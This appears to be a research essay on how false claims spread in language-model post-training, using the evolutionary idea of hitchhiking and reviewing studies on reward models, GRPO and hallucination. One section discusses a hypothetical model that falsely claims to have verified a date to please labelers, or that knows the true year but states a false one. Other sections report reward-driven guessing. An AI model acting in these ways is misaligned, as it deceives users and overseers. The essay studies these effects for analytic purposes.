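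Jerry Fodor, a philosopher, and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, a cognitive scientist, attacked the distinction in their 2010 book *What Darwin Got Wrong*. One of their examples was the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. If every creature that pumps also thumps, they argued, natural selection cannot select for one and not the other. The claim that it selected for pumping is a claim about what would have happened to creatures whose hearts pumped silently, and there were none. In their view, such a claim could be true only if a mind had chosen pumping or if there were general laws about which traits succeed. Selection has no mind, and they thought success depends too heavily on circumstances for there to be such laws.

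Sober replies that "selection for" is an ordinary causal claim. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept that a drinker can find out whether whiskey or ice causes tipsiness by trying each without the other. Biologists do much the same when they disable one of two genes that always occur together. Sober also thinks there are general laws of the kind Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini deny. In Ronald Fisher's model of sex ratios, for instance, if males outnumber females in a population of a certain kind, there will be selection for having daughters. The outcome depends on circumstances, but this is no objection, since the gravitational pull on the Earth also depends on where everything else is.

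The two critics also objected to the toy, saying that whether it sorts for large balls or small ones depends on what its user wants. Sober agreed, but answered that it sorts by size and not by color in either case. Fodor later denied that the book rules out facts about "selection for" and said its thesis was that there can be no theory of such facts.

Sober has the stronger argument, but part of the objection still holds and matters for training. He grants that if two traits always occur together, one is selected exactly when the other is. Likewise, if every good explanation in a group of rollouts comes with "1942", GRPO gives the explanation and the year the same credit. There is still a fact about which of them caused the reward, and it depends on what the reward would have been with a different year. The update doesn't contain that information, so finding out requires changing the year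 and scoring the answer again.

Such an experiment has to compare explanations that compete with each other. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011) discusses a warning about this from the philosophers Goode and Griffiths (1995). It makes sense to ask whether selection favored a polar bear's coat for being warm or for being heavy, but they argued that it makes no sense to ask whether selection favored it for being warm or for increasing fitness, because warmth is how the coat increased fitness. Those two descriptions belong to different levels of explanation, so they don't compete.

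Artiga thinks they applied a sound idea to the wrong example. Being red and being colored are properties at different levels, because nothing can be red without being colored. But a coat can be warm without increasing fitness, so Sober's question about the coat is legitimate.

The bridge date passes even Artiga's stricter test, since an answer can't say "1942" without giving an exact year. Suppose a rater prefers an exact year to "around 1940" but doesn't know which year is right. Rewarding this answer for being exact meant rewarding "1942", because that was the exact year it gave. The false year scored higher than "around 1940" would have, but its falsity was incidental because "1940" would have scored the same.

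### From genes to responses

With these distinctions in hand, the biological terms translate roughly as follows.

| Evolution | Royal Road | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Chromosome | Bit string | Response |
| Gene variant | Value of a bit | Claim |
| Population | 128 strings | The policy's probabilities for all possible responses |
| Fitness | Score of the string | Reward |
| Linkage | Bits that crossover rarely separates | Statistical dependence between claims |
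| Recombination | Crossover | Drawing a new response, in part |

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, made the translation exact with an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe evolving populations. For a trait that can be read off the text, such as the presence of a false date, it says

change in the trait's frequency = covariance of w and the trait

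where w is a response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. If 10 percent of responses contain the false date, and an update makes those responses 5 percent more likely on average, the date's frequency rises by half a percentage point. Traits inside the model, such as patterns in its activity, need a second term, because the same text can produce different activity after the update.

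The equation follows from the definition of w, so it holds whatever made the probabilities change, including hitchhiking, drift and direct reward for a trait. The covariance derived earlier for the bridge date was with the reward itself, so it excluded drift. Soubki and colleagues describe their equation as a way of accounting for changes between checkpoints, not as a forecast.

Their cleanest experiment used a table of probabilities instead of a language model. It had 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each. Every answer had a hidden quality that set its chance of being rewarded, and either had or lacked a trait that the reward ignored. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more frequent when the researchers had made it more common among good answers, and rarer when they had made it more common among bad ones. This is hitchhiking in the strict sense, because the trait had no effect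 on reward. But each answer in the table is an indivisible choice, so a good answer that has the trait can never appear without it. In this respect, the table resembles a population of bacteria that don't recombine.

Soubki and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic with a hint from the user. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right. When hints were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in a separate test. It did not when hints were right 10 or 25 percent of the time, or absent. The researchers call this hitchhiking because the reward did not explicitly target hint-following, but by Sober's definition it looks more like selection for hint-following. The example question has four options, so a guess is right 25 percent of the time. Following hints earns more reward than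 guessing only when hints are right more often than that, and the model picked up the habit only under those conditions.

In a third experiment, they tracked 15 internal features of a model that was learning grade-school math. Features that at first correlated with correct answers generally became more active, and those that correlated with wrong answers became less active, leveling off after three to five updates. Because they chose the features by correlation, the result doesn't show whether any of them helped produce the right answers.

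The speed at which a variant spreads carries over less well. In the replicator equation, a standard model of selection, a variant's share grows at a rate equal to that share times the variant's advantage over the average. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) shows that natural policy gradient follows this rule for a softmax policy, which converts raw scores into probabilities. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) finds that the plain gradient only resembles the rule, because the raw score changes at this rate instead of the share. With two options, a favored option spreads about 25 times more slowly at a 1 percent share than at 50 percent under the replicator equation, and about 640 times more slowly under the plain gradient. A rare claim that accompanies a real advantage should therefore spread much more slowly at first in plain policy-gradient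 training than a rare gene would.

### Does a new rollout break the link?

When a genetic algorithm copies a winning string, the copy keeps any given 0 with a probability of 99.5 percent before crossover, because mutation flips only one bit in 200. GRPO changes the policy slightly after rewarding an answer that contains "1942", but it does not copy the answer, so the model samples the year again in its next answer. If the update raises the logit of "1942" by 0.01, the probability of the false year rises from 10 percent to about 10.1 percent. The next good explanation will most likely contain the right year, and rewarding it will make "1942" less likely.

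Some search algorithms, called estimation-of-distribution algorithms, store a probability for each bit, draw every string from those probabilities, and shift them toward the best strings. Since they draw each bit separately, no lasting link between bits can form. Accidental hitchhiking is therefore replaced by drift, in which the probability of a bit with no effect on the score wanders until the bit is nearly always 0 or nearly always 1. *General Univariate Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (2022) describes this as genetic drift.

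*Sharp Bounds for Genetic Drift in Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* (2019) proves that, for one common algorithm of this type, the expected time until drift leaves a neutral bit stuck grows in proportion to μ/ρ², where μ is the number of winning strings used in each update and ρ is the step size. Halving the step size makes drift take four times as long, while useful learning should take only about twice as long. Smaller steps and more samples should also slow drift when a language model is trained, though the proof doesn't cover language models.

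However, each token a language model generates depends on the text before it, and a new rollout reproduces that dependence. Sexual reproduction gradually weakens associations between genes. For two genes on different chromosomes, the association halves every generation, so about 0.1 percent of it remains after ten. In the earlier example, detailed answers misdated the collapse more often than brief ones. Sampling ten thousand more answers would not change that difference, because it is part of the policy, which only an update can change. New rollouts therefore break up coincidences, such as one good explanation that happened to come with the wrong year, but they preserve any tendency of good explanations to come with wrong years.

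Distance also limits hitchhiking less in text than on a chromosome. Genes that are far apart separate easily, but an opening phrase can influence a claim hundreds of tokens later.

Repeated training on stored responses is closer to copying. It can turn a coincidence into a dependence, which later rollouts will then reproduce.

Updates also spread to other prompts through shared parameters, which has no equivalent in linkage. A better biological comparison is pleiotropy, in which one gene has two effects. Selection for the useful effect also spreads the other, even if it is harmful. The same could happen in training if the parameters that make a model explain the twisting deck in detail also made it give exact years it doesn't know. Drawing more rollouts wouldn't separate these two habits, just as recombination can't separate two effects of the same gene. Separating them would require a reward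 that treats them differently, or examples in which one is useful without the other.

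## How can one tell whether a false claim earned the reward or only came along with it?

One can test whether a false claim earned the reward by changing only that claim and scoring the answer again. If the score changes, it depended on the claim. The bridge answer needs two edits, one that corrects 1942 to 1940 and one that removes the year. In this table of invented scores, the original answer always earns 7.

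| What the reward depended on | With 1942 | With 1940 | With no year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the year | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| The false year itself | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| An exact year, right or wrong | 7 | 7 | 6 |

If the answer scores 7 with the false year, with the correct year, and with no year, the false year is incidental. If correcting the year lowers the score by a point, the reward favored the false year, which could happen when a labeler wrongly believes that the bridge fell in 1942. If removing the year lowers the score by a point but correcting it doesn't, the answer earned that point by being specific. Removing the year isn't enough to tell these last two cases apart, because it lowers the score in both.

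The score might also rise to 8 when the year is corrected, which would mean that the error lowered the score by a point. The answer with the error can still score higher than the others in its group, as a 7 did earlier against scores of 5, 5 and 3, and training then reinforces the error even though the reward penalized it.

A reward model rarely gives two different texts exactly the same score, so the score should count as unchanged if correcting the year moves it no more than harmless edits do, such as replacing "fell" with "collapsed". A human labeler who sees two answers that differ only in the year will look at the year, but might have skipped it when judging one answer alone. It is therefore safer to give the versions to different labelers and compare averages.

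An edit can also lower the score by making the answer contradict itself. This could happen if 1942 were changed to 1940 in an answer that goes on to say the country was at war when the bridge fell.

Correcting a false claim and rescoring the response with the rest unchanged misses any effect the claim had on the text after it. If the reward depends only on the final answer, editing the reasoning leaves the score the same, even if a false step led the model to that answer. Detecting such an effect requires letting the model continue from the corrected step.

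Removing the year takes more rewriting than correcting it, and a language model that does the rewriting tends to change other things as well. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), a method for finding out what reward models respond to, has a language model change the trait and then change it back, and compares the scores of the two rewrites instead of using the original. If the rewriter always fixes typos, neither rewrite has typos and the effect cancels. The method gives the right average if the side changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the reward simply adds to the trait's effect. A rewriter that made the whole answer vaguer when it removed the year would therefore do no harm if it left the answer vague when it put the year back, but would distort the estimate if it restored the precision too.

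Correcting false years that the model wrote itself can also give a different result from inserting false years into correct answers. Training acts on the model's own errors, so these are the ones to correct. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, reports that the models it tested had the most trouble picking out the accurate answer when the inaccurate ones contained natural errors, and less when another model was told to insert subtle errors. Planted errors can therefore make a reward model seem better at detecting false claims than it is.

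### Why chosen and rejected responses can't settle it

One could simply count how often the false claim appears on the winning side of preference pairs. But the two responses in a real pair usually differ in many ways, and the count mixes their effects together. For average rewards, the mixture is

difference in mean reward = effect of the false year on the answers that contain it + difference there would have been anyway

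In the earlier example, detailed answers scored higher and also misdated the collapse more often. There, the first term was zero and the second was 0.69 points. Reber and colleagues call this comparison of means "naive" because it can show a large effect for a trait that has no effect on the reward model's score.

The naive difference still helps predict whether the false year will spread, because the average push on the date depends on it. The edit shows why the year spreads, and therefore how to stop it. If labelers are rewarding the falsehood itself, they need better information. If the year only accompanies detail that labelers reward, better information would help only if they also started marking answers down for the error.

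Asking labelers for their reasons is a weak substitute for the edit. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment in which annotators failed to notice when researchers swapped their stated preferences. People who don't notice that their choice has changed can't be relied on to explain why they made it, though the experiment wasn't about false claims.

### A worked example from style

In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (October 2026), Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues combined preference data with edited sentences to study why contrasts such as "X rather than Y" and "not X but Y" have become more common in research papers on language processing. Their main subject, "rather than", appeared about seven times as often per thousand words in papers from 2026 as in papers from 2019. The study is about style and doesn't test truth, but its method would also work for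 a false date.

They first took four public preference datasets and estimated how much each construction changed a response's odds of being chosen, allowing for length.

| Dataset | Who judged | Odds ratio for "rather than" | Odds ratio for "not X but Y" |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Tülu 3 mixture | GPT-4o | 1.09 | 0.81 |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 1.37 | 1.06 |
| HelpSteer3 | People | 1.24 | 1.25 |

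An odds ratio of 1.37 means that if only one of two equally long responses contains "rather than", that response wins about 58 percent of the time. People's choices favored "rather than" more than the AI judges' choices did. The AI judges tended to choose against "not X but Y", and only the HelpSteer3 raters clearly chose in its favor.

These figures can't show that the phrase itself caused any response to win its comparison, because responses that contain "rather than" may also be more careful or better informed, and the regression controls only for length.

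So Zamaraeva and colleagues also edited 424 sentences containing "rather than" from research papers. They had four open reward models score three versions of each sentence: the original, one with the "rather than" clause deleted, and one with that clause replaced by another of about the same length that drew no contrast. The table gives the average differences in score.

| Reward model | Original minus deleted | Same-length clause minus deleted | Original minus same-length clause |
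|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.54 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2.46 | 1.33 | 1.13 |

The neutral clause earned between 54 and 70 percent of the gain that the original "rather than" clause earned over deletion, so most of the effect came from having more text in that place. Deletion alone would have made all four models seem to strongly favor "rather than". The original still scored higher than the neutral clause in 67 to 71 percent of sentences, and differences in positive or negative tone didn't account for this. The remaining gain might be a reward for contrast or for the original clause's specific content, since each sentence had only one replacement. The four reward models also come from one family, so others may behave differently.

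Changing the year in the bridge answer from 1942 to 1940 changes only whether the statement is true, because its length and precision stay the same. Deleting the year would also remove text and information, as deleting the clause did.

Even a clear result from such a test doesn't prove that training made the trait more common. Zamaraeva and colleagues had three versions of Tülu 3 8B, an open model, write papers from real titles and abstracts. The phrase "rather than" was no more frequent after preference training and reinforcement learning than before. The papers were short and contained few instances, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. The reward models do favor the phrase, but it remains a conjecture that this contributed to the phrase's rise.

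### Do raters and reward models favor falsehoods?

Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, ran a test close to the bridge edit. They made two copies of each answer, which ranged from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They inserted a false statement into one copy and a similar but true statement at the same place in the other, then checked whether a judge preferred the true copy. GPT-4o did worse as answers grew longer and missed more errors in the middle than at either end. A smaller reward model that outputs only a score held up better on long answers, but it caught errors more reliably when they came near the end.

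A judge might lower an answer's score for a wrong year in the last paragraph but miss the same error halfway through. An error that the judge misses is incidental. The false claim itself earns reward only if the judge scores the false copy higher on average than the accurate one, and missing errors doesn't cause that.

Reward models favor some traits that people don't. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used the double-rewriting method to make matched pairs of answers that differed mainly in one trait, such as length, jargon or vagueness. They collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per trait. For vagueness and jargon, four reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Across the five traits tested, having more of a trait had a correlation of −0.12 with human preference and +0.36 with reward model preference.

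This result bears on the bridge example, even though vague answers aren't false, because it goes against the assumption that raters reward exact detail. A reward model that favors many broad statements over a few specific ones might score the answer higher if it left out the year. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague claims may go unpenalized in training data because they are harder to prove wrong.

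Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) make the most direct claim about falsehood in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*. They say annotators often prefer a fluent or confident answer even when it is wrong. In their example, an annotator comparing answers about Australia's capital might prefer "The capital of Australia is Sydney, its largest and most iconic city" to the plain answer "Canberra". They cite earlier work for this tendency and did not measure it themselves.

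The Australian example also fails the counterfactual test, because the two answers differ in more than the city. A fair comparison would use an equally confident sentence about Canberra, perhaps "The capital of Australia is Canberra, a planned city between Sydney and Melbourne". If annotators liked that at least as much as the Sydney answer, they were rewarding elaboration, and the false claim came along with it. If they still preferred the Sydney answer, they probably believed Sydney was the capital.

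Chaduvula and colleagues' method, F-DPO, can be used without determining whether a false claim earned the reward or only came along with it. It uses GPT-4o-mini to label every response in a preference dataset as factual or hallucinated, meaning judged factually wrong. When the preferred response is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them. It then trains as DPO does, except that it subtracts a fixed margin from the measured preference when the preferred response is factual and the rejected one is hallucinated. This keeps the training signal on those pairs from fading as soon as it would in DPO.

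In tests by Chaduvula and colleagues, ordinary DPO raised the share of responses with noticeable factual errors in five of seven models, while F-DPO gave a lower share than DPO in all seven. For Qwen3-8B, the share fell from 42.4 percent before training to 8.4 percent with F-DPO. The researchers attribute the rise under ordinary DPO to a preference for fluency and confidence. The rise would also fit errors that merely came along with better answers, because either would make false responses win more often.

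F-DPO still gives one verdict to a whole response, so it can penalize true claims that accompany an incidental false one. Suppose a labeler preferred the earlier answer A, which explained torsional flutter and gave the year as 1942, over answer B, which said only "high winds" and gave 1940, because of A's explanation. If the judge marks A as hallucinated because of the year, F-DPO swaps the two responses so that B becomes the winner, and training penalizes A's good explanation along with the wrong date.

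### When is a false output deceptive?

The selected-effects account in the philosophy of biology offers a narrower standard for deception than whether an output leads someone to believe something untrue, which every convincing error does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes this account, on which a trait's function is the effect that caused selection to keep it. Selection kept the heart because it pumps blood, so pumping is its function and the thumping sound is a side effect.

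Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that learning from feedback can create functions as natural selection does. Training keeps some features of a system, such as behavioral dispositions or combinations of network weights, and alters others, depending on the effects of what the system does. If training stabilizes a feature because of some effect, producing that effect is the feature's function. Philosophers disagree about which kinds of selection can ground functions, but many accounts include some form of learning.

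On this view, the counterfactual test helps decide whether we can call a false claim deceptive. If the false year never affected the score, its power to mislead can't explain why the model gives it. Misleading readers is then not the function of saying 1942, even if many readers are misled. If labelers wanted an exact year and couldn't check it, the habit of giving exact years may have the function of satisfying them. Misleading them is still a side effect, since the right year would have satisfied them just as well. If a labeler already believed that the bridge fell in 1942, the answer was rewarded for agreeing and didn't make the labeler any more wrong.

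A false claim is a better candidate for having the function of misleading if it earns reward only because someone believes it. Suppose the model adds that it has checked the date against the state's records, which it can't access, and labelers give higher scores to answers they think the model has checked. Replacing that sentence with the honest "I haven't checked this date" lowers the score. If training keeps the habit because of the higher scores, then on Butlin's account the habit plausibly has the function of convincing labelers of something untrue.

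A model could have a habit whose function is to mislead without having the goal of misleading. Butlin treats having a goal as a further condition, which a system meets only if its learning takes account of how its outputs affect later inputs and, through them, later reward.

It is also hard to say which effect counts as the function. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down to sediment without oxygen, where they can live. The philosopher Fred Dretske pointed out that we could describe the magnets' function as indicating either oxygen-free sediment or magnetic north, because they indicate the first by indicating the second. The false assurance about the records raises the same problem. It gets a higher score by reassuring labelers, and it reassures them by making them believe something false, so its function could be any of the three. More edits can narrow this down. If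 a true statement that reassured labelers equally well earned the same score, the reward depended on reassurance and didn't require the falsehood.

### Claims that change status

A claim can start out incidental and begin to earn reward later. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 response pairs from the data used to train their four reward models. When only one response in a pair contained jargon, people had chosen that response 54.4 percent of the time. A reward model trained on such an imbalance can learn to treat jargon as a sign of quality and score it higher, even if people chose those responses for other reasons. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found in *Alignment Tampering* that a reward model can learn to favor a trait even when the original judge disfavored it in matched pairs, if the trait accompanies the responses that the judge chose.

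The counterfactual test can therefore give different results with the labelers' scores than with the reward model's. The reward model's scores show what training is strengthening now, because the policy learns from them. Whether the labelers wanted that behavior has to be checked with their own scores.

Biology has the same difficulty with traits whose use has changed. A penguin's flippers descend from wings that earlier birds used to fly, but flight is no longer their function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "modern history" versions of the selected-effects account, on which function depends on recent selection. On these versions, a false assurance that first spread by accident could gain a function once it started to earn reward, and lose that function if developers fixed the reward.

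If every rollout comes to contain the assurance, however, group-relative training can no longer select for or against it, just as it can't with a false date that appears in every rollout. The encyclopedia mentions Schwartz's proposal that traits which stop varying for a time keep their function as long as they remain useful. By that rule, the assurance would keep its function as long as removing it would still lower the score.

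### What did training select?

So far the test has treated the claim as what training strengthens. But training changes the model's parameters, and more than one internal pattern could have produced the same sentence. In the behavioral selection model, a way of predicting how training will affect an AI system's motives, a pattern gains influence when the behavior it causes leads training to strengthen it. If several patterns cause the same rewarded behavior, the reward doesn't distinguish between them.

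The year 1942 could come from any of the patterns below.

| Pattern inside the model | Likely behavior when the reader can easily check the year |
|---|---|
| A mistaken association between the bridge and 1942 | Still gives 1942 |
| A habit of giving exact details, known or not | Still gives an exact year |
| A tendency to write whatever the reader will believe | Hedges, or gives only a year it has good reason to think is right |

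All of them produce the same answer for a labeler who can't check the date, so editing the answer won't show which one was responsible. To find out, one has to change the situation and see what the model writes. The difference matters in use because the mistaken association affects answers about one bridge, whereas the tendency to write what readers will believe could produce false claims on any subject they can't check.

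The broader patterns may gain more because training has more occasions to strengthen them. A habit of giving exact detail can earn reward on thousands of prompts, while an association with 1942 can earn it on very few. A tendency to write whatever readers will believe could also earn reward on unfamiliar prompts where exact detail doesn't help.

That isn't decisive, because training can strengthen only patterns that influence the sampled responses. If the same few things earn reward on most prompts, narrow habits may be enough to score well. A model that loses reward early in training for a few clumsy false assurances may also stop producing them before it ever produces a convincing one.

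The behavioral selection model also allows for a change in belief. Suppose a mistaken labeler keeps rewarding 1942. The model might start storing 1942 as the year of the collapse, or it might keep storing 1940 and learn that labelers prefer 1942. It would give labelers the same answer either way, but in the second case it would resemble someone who knows the truth and says something else. One way to look for the difference is to ask for the year in a task where no labeler's opinion is involved, such as writing a program that calculates the bridge's age when it fell. If the model uses 1940 in the program and still tells labelers 1942, it still stores the right year.

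## How common are false claims in rewarded responses, and does training add to them?

The bridge answer with the false year is a made-up example. How much the problem matters in real training depends on how often rewarded responses contain false claims, and on whether training makes those claims more frequent. False claims can be common even if training doesn't add to them, as when half of a model's rewarded answers contain one both before and after training.

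### False claims in sampled responses

In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from Qwen3-8B, an open model, to financial questions that had to be answered using figures in supplied documents. They counted a statement as hallucinated if the documents contradicted or didn't support it, so some of these statements may be true. Hallucinated tokens made up 2.77 percent of a response on average, with a median of 1.87 percent. In a 300-token answer, that would be six to eight tokens, enough for a wrong figure or two.

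Yet 94.7 percent of the groups of eight rollouts contained at least one response with a hallucination. With eight rollouts per group, a rate as low as 31 percent per response could produce this figure. The median suggests a higher rate. Unless Li and colleagues excluded error-free responses when calculating it, a median above zero means that at least half of the responses contained hallucinated tokens.

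The pilot didn't sort responses by reward, but groups in which at least five of the eight rollouts hallucinated accounted for 76.6 percent of all hallucinations. If four rollouts in such a group receive the higher rewards, at least one of them must contain a hallucination, because at most three rollouts in the group have none. Li and colleagues were worried about the reverse case, where a reward that penalizes hallucination also penalizes the roughly 97 percent of tokens that aren't hallucinated.

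*FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 questions that each require combining several facts. DeepSeek had trained the model to imitate its R1 reasoning model. True and false statements often appeared in the same rollout, and even in the same reasoning step. When all the statements in a rollout or step shared one credit, a substantial portion of them received credit with the wrong sign, either positive for a false statement or negative for a true one.

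Xie and colleagues later measured how often a checker's verdict on a fact reversed the sign of the rollout's shared advantage. Their training method mixes the two, and for 10.7 percent of the passages stating facts, the mixture had the opposite sign to the shared advantage. The sign can flip only if the verdict gets more than half the weight, so the checker probably disagreed with the shared advantage in more than 10.7 percent of these passages. Some of the disagreements will be the checker's own mistakes.

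The 10.7 percent also includes true facts in unsuccessful rollouts, such as the correct year, 1940, in the answer that gave an earthquake as the cause. Counting their negative credit as wrong assumes credit by correctness, under which a true statement deserves positive credit regardless of its effect on the score. Under credit by contribution, a claim that didn't affect the score deserves zero credit, whether true or false.

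### Four ways training can add false claims

Suppose a model makes more false claims after training than before. Hitchhiking is one possible reason, but there are at least three others.

| Process | What happens | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiking | A false claim gets credit that other content earned | Whether the increase disappears when incidental claims get no credit |
| Rewarded guessing | The model answers where it used to admit ignorance | How often it declines to answer |
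| Forgetting | Training on one subject damages knowledge of another | Accuracy on facts the model used to know |
| More claims | The model says more, and each claim is as likely to be false as before | The share of claims that are false |

Sequence-level rewards can cause all four. Only hitchhiking depends on how training divides credit within a response, so it is the only one that dividing credit more finely would fix directly. With guessing, for example, the guess itself sometimes earns the reward, and more accurate credit would then reinforce it more.

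### The same reward with different questions

As a baseline for their own method, Xie and colleagues trained two small models with GRPO, rewarding only a correct final answer and the required format. One version trained on about 8,500 math problems. The other trained on the same problems plus 2,000 questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia.

| Model and test | Before training | Math only | Math and knowledge |
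|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, TruthfulQA | 30.41 | 18.12 | 42.59 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SimpleQA | 1.33 | 0.79 | 2.52 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | 32.20 | 54.80 | 53.22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TruthfulQA | 22.93 | 14.20 | 35.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SimpleQA | 1.28 | 0.67 | 2.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 27.20 | 42.60 | 41.20 |

TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the score is the percentage of truthful answers. SimpleQA tests recall of obscure facts.

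Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell 12 points after training without the knowledge questions but rose 12 points after training with them, and adding them did little harm to its mathematics performance. Llama showed the same pattern. Both versions of the training used outcome rewards with equal credit, so such rewards don't always make a model less truthful. We would expect this result if updates from prompts that reward correct facts spread to other prompts.

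It's less clear why training on mathematics alone did harm. Solutions to math problems contain few statements about history or health, so training had little opportunity to reinforce false ones directly. Forgetting could explain the harm. So could a new habit of always giving a definite answer, because TruthfulQA counts declining to answer as truthful. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

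These tests also grade only answers, so they would miss a false statement in the reasoning that led to a correct answer. The baselines show that outcome rewards don't always make a model less truthful, but incidental false claims could still have become more common in both versions.

### Reasoning models and ordinary models

Comparisons between finished models seem to give simpler results. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), from researchers at Meta and the University of Washington, reports that reasoning models hallucinate substantially more than ordinary models in long factual answers. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six reasoning models with six ordinary counterparts on three tests and also found that the reasoning models hallucinated much more. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, scored 53.0 percent on TruthfulQA, while its reasoning counterpart R1 scored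 45.2 percent.

But four of the six reasoning models were trained to imitate text from R1. That training used no rewards, so its effects can't come directly from how a reward was shared among tokens. The models may still have copied habits that rewards had strengthened in R1, much as OpenAI's later models learned to mention goblins from rewarded outputs.

One of the three tests also gave strange results. It asks which of two candidate answers to a question is correct, and the imitation-trained Qwen with 7 billion parameters scored 11.6 percent. Forgetting can't explain this score, since random guessing would get about 50 percent. Either the model systematically chose false answers or, more plausibly, it often failed to return either candidate in the expected form. Li and Ng's list of error types includes incomplete outputs and answers that didn't match the reference text.

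To look for causes, Li and Ng read 200 responses to this test in which R1 was wrong and V3 had been right. Most of the errors came from false steps in the reasoning. Li and Ng suspect that outcome rewards cause these errors, because such rewards don't score intermediate steps. But R1's final answer was wrong in every case, so an outcome reward would have penalized the response. The sample excluded responses with correct answers, where a false claim could be rewarded along with the answer.

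Their mathematical analysis proposes three causes, and hitchhiking isn't among them:

- **Noisy updates.** When correct answers are rare, most rollouts teach the model nothing and a few produce large jumps. In their simplified setting, if one rollout in a hundred succeeds, the variance of the update is 99 times the square of its average. Noise makes learning less stable, but on its own it favors false claims no more than true ones.
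- **Varied outputs.** To find a rewarded answer, the model has to keep trying different things, and some will be false. This describes what a successful search needs, not what training necessarily does. In the training that *Momentum for Reasoning* tracked, the model's uncertainty fell.
- **Getting stuck.** A model that always gives the same wrong answer gets no gradient, much like the earlier case of a false date in every rollout. This explains how an error survives but not how it spread in the first place.

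Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared R1 and V3 on different tests and got the opposite result. R1 scored higher than V3 on both SimpleQA (28.5 percent against 23.8) and TriviaQA (79.0 percent against 76.8). They also grouped twelve reasoning models by how developers had trained them. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a version of the model or a related model without the reasoning training.

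| Training | Models | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of worked reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| Imitation only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

Reinforcement learning therefore accompanied both the most consistent gains and the largest losses. One of those gains comes from Yao and colleagues, who compared Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off. Their comparison measures the benefit of reasoning before answering, but gives little evidence of how training changed the model's knowledge.

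Yao and colleagues report that some of the models that got worse repeated the same flawed reasoning in different words, and some gave a final answer that didn't match their reasoning. The models' confidence also became a poorer guide to whether they were right. Based on the size of the parameter changes, Yao and colleagues argue that forgetting can't fully explain the decline. They didn't test hitchhiking, and guessing can't be detected from accuracy alone, because declining to answer lowers accuracy as much as answering wrongly.

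### Questions without an answer

Among possible causes, rewarded guessing has the clearest evidence. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on competition mathematics with a reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Under this reward, a guess with any chance of being right earns more reward on average than saying "I don't know".

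They then tested the models on unanswerable questions. One asks which number was erased from a list of consecutive integers if the rest average 35 7/17. The original problem gave the first number in the list, but the altered version omits it, so many answers are possible. A model trained in the usual way assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37. On a set of unanswerable word problems written by people, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30 percent of the time before training and 8 percent afterwards. The other three models ended at 1 percent or less.

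Shi and colleagues next replaced 10 percent of the training questions with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. After this training, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer the same word problems 81 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent after ordinary training. The improvement came from changing which responses earned the reward, since each response still received a single reward and credit was divided among its tokens as before.

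The results varied. A 1.5-billion-parameter math model hardly changed when 10 percent of its training questions were unanswerable, and needed about 30 percent to change clearly. Accuracy on answerable problems mostly fell by five points or less, but three models lost seven to ten points on one contest.

Shi and colleagues used PPO, whose value function can give different tokens different credit. That didn't stop the guessing, and even a perfect value function wouldn't have, because the reward depends on the final answer. An invented answer in this experiment is a direct attempt to earn that reward, not an incidental false claim.

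They also report that the effect of training on mathematics carried over to unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Qwen2.5-7B refused 94 percent of these with the added training questions and 1 percent without them. But all five of their tests with answerable questions were mathematical. A model that refused every factual question, including easy ones, would score 100 percent on the factual test, so part of this gain could be indiscriminate refusal.

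### More claims, more errors

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, trained models to write long answers under several rewards. One reward depended only on how much of a question-specific checklist the answer covered, with no separate check on whether its statements were supported. After training with this reward, Qwen3-4B made 36 factual claims per answer, up from 16, and the share of its answers with no unsupported statement fell from 21.4 to 9.7 percent. For a second model, claims per answer rose from 19.4 to 34.5, and the share of answers with no unsupported statement fell from 20.6 to 14.9 percent.

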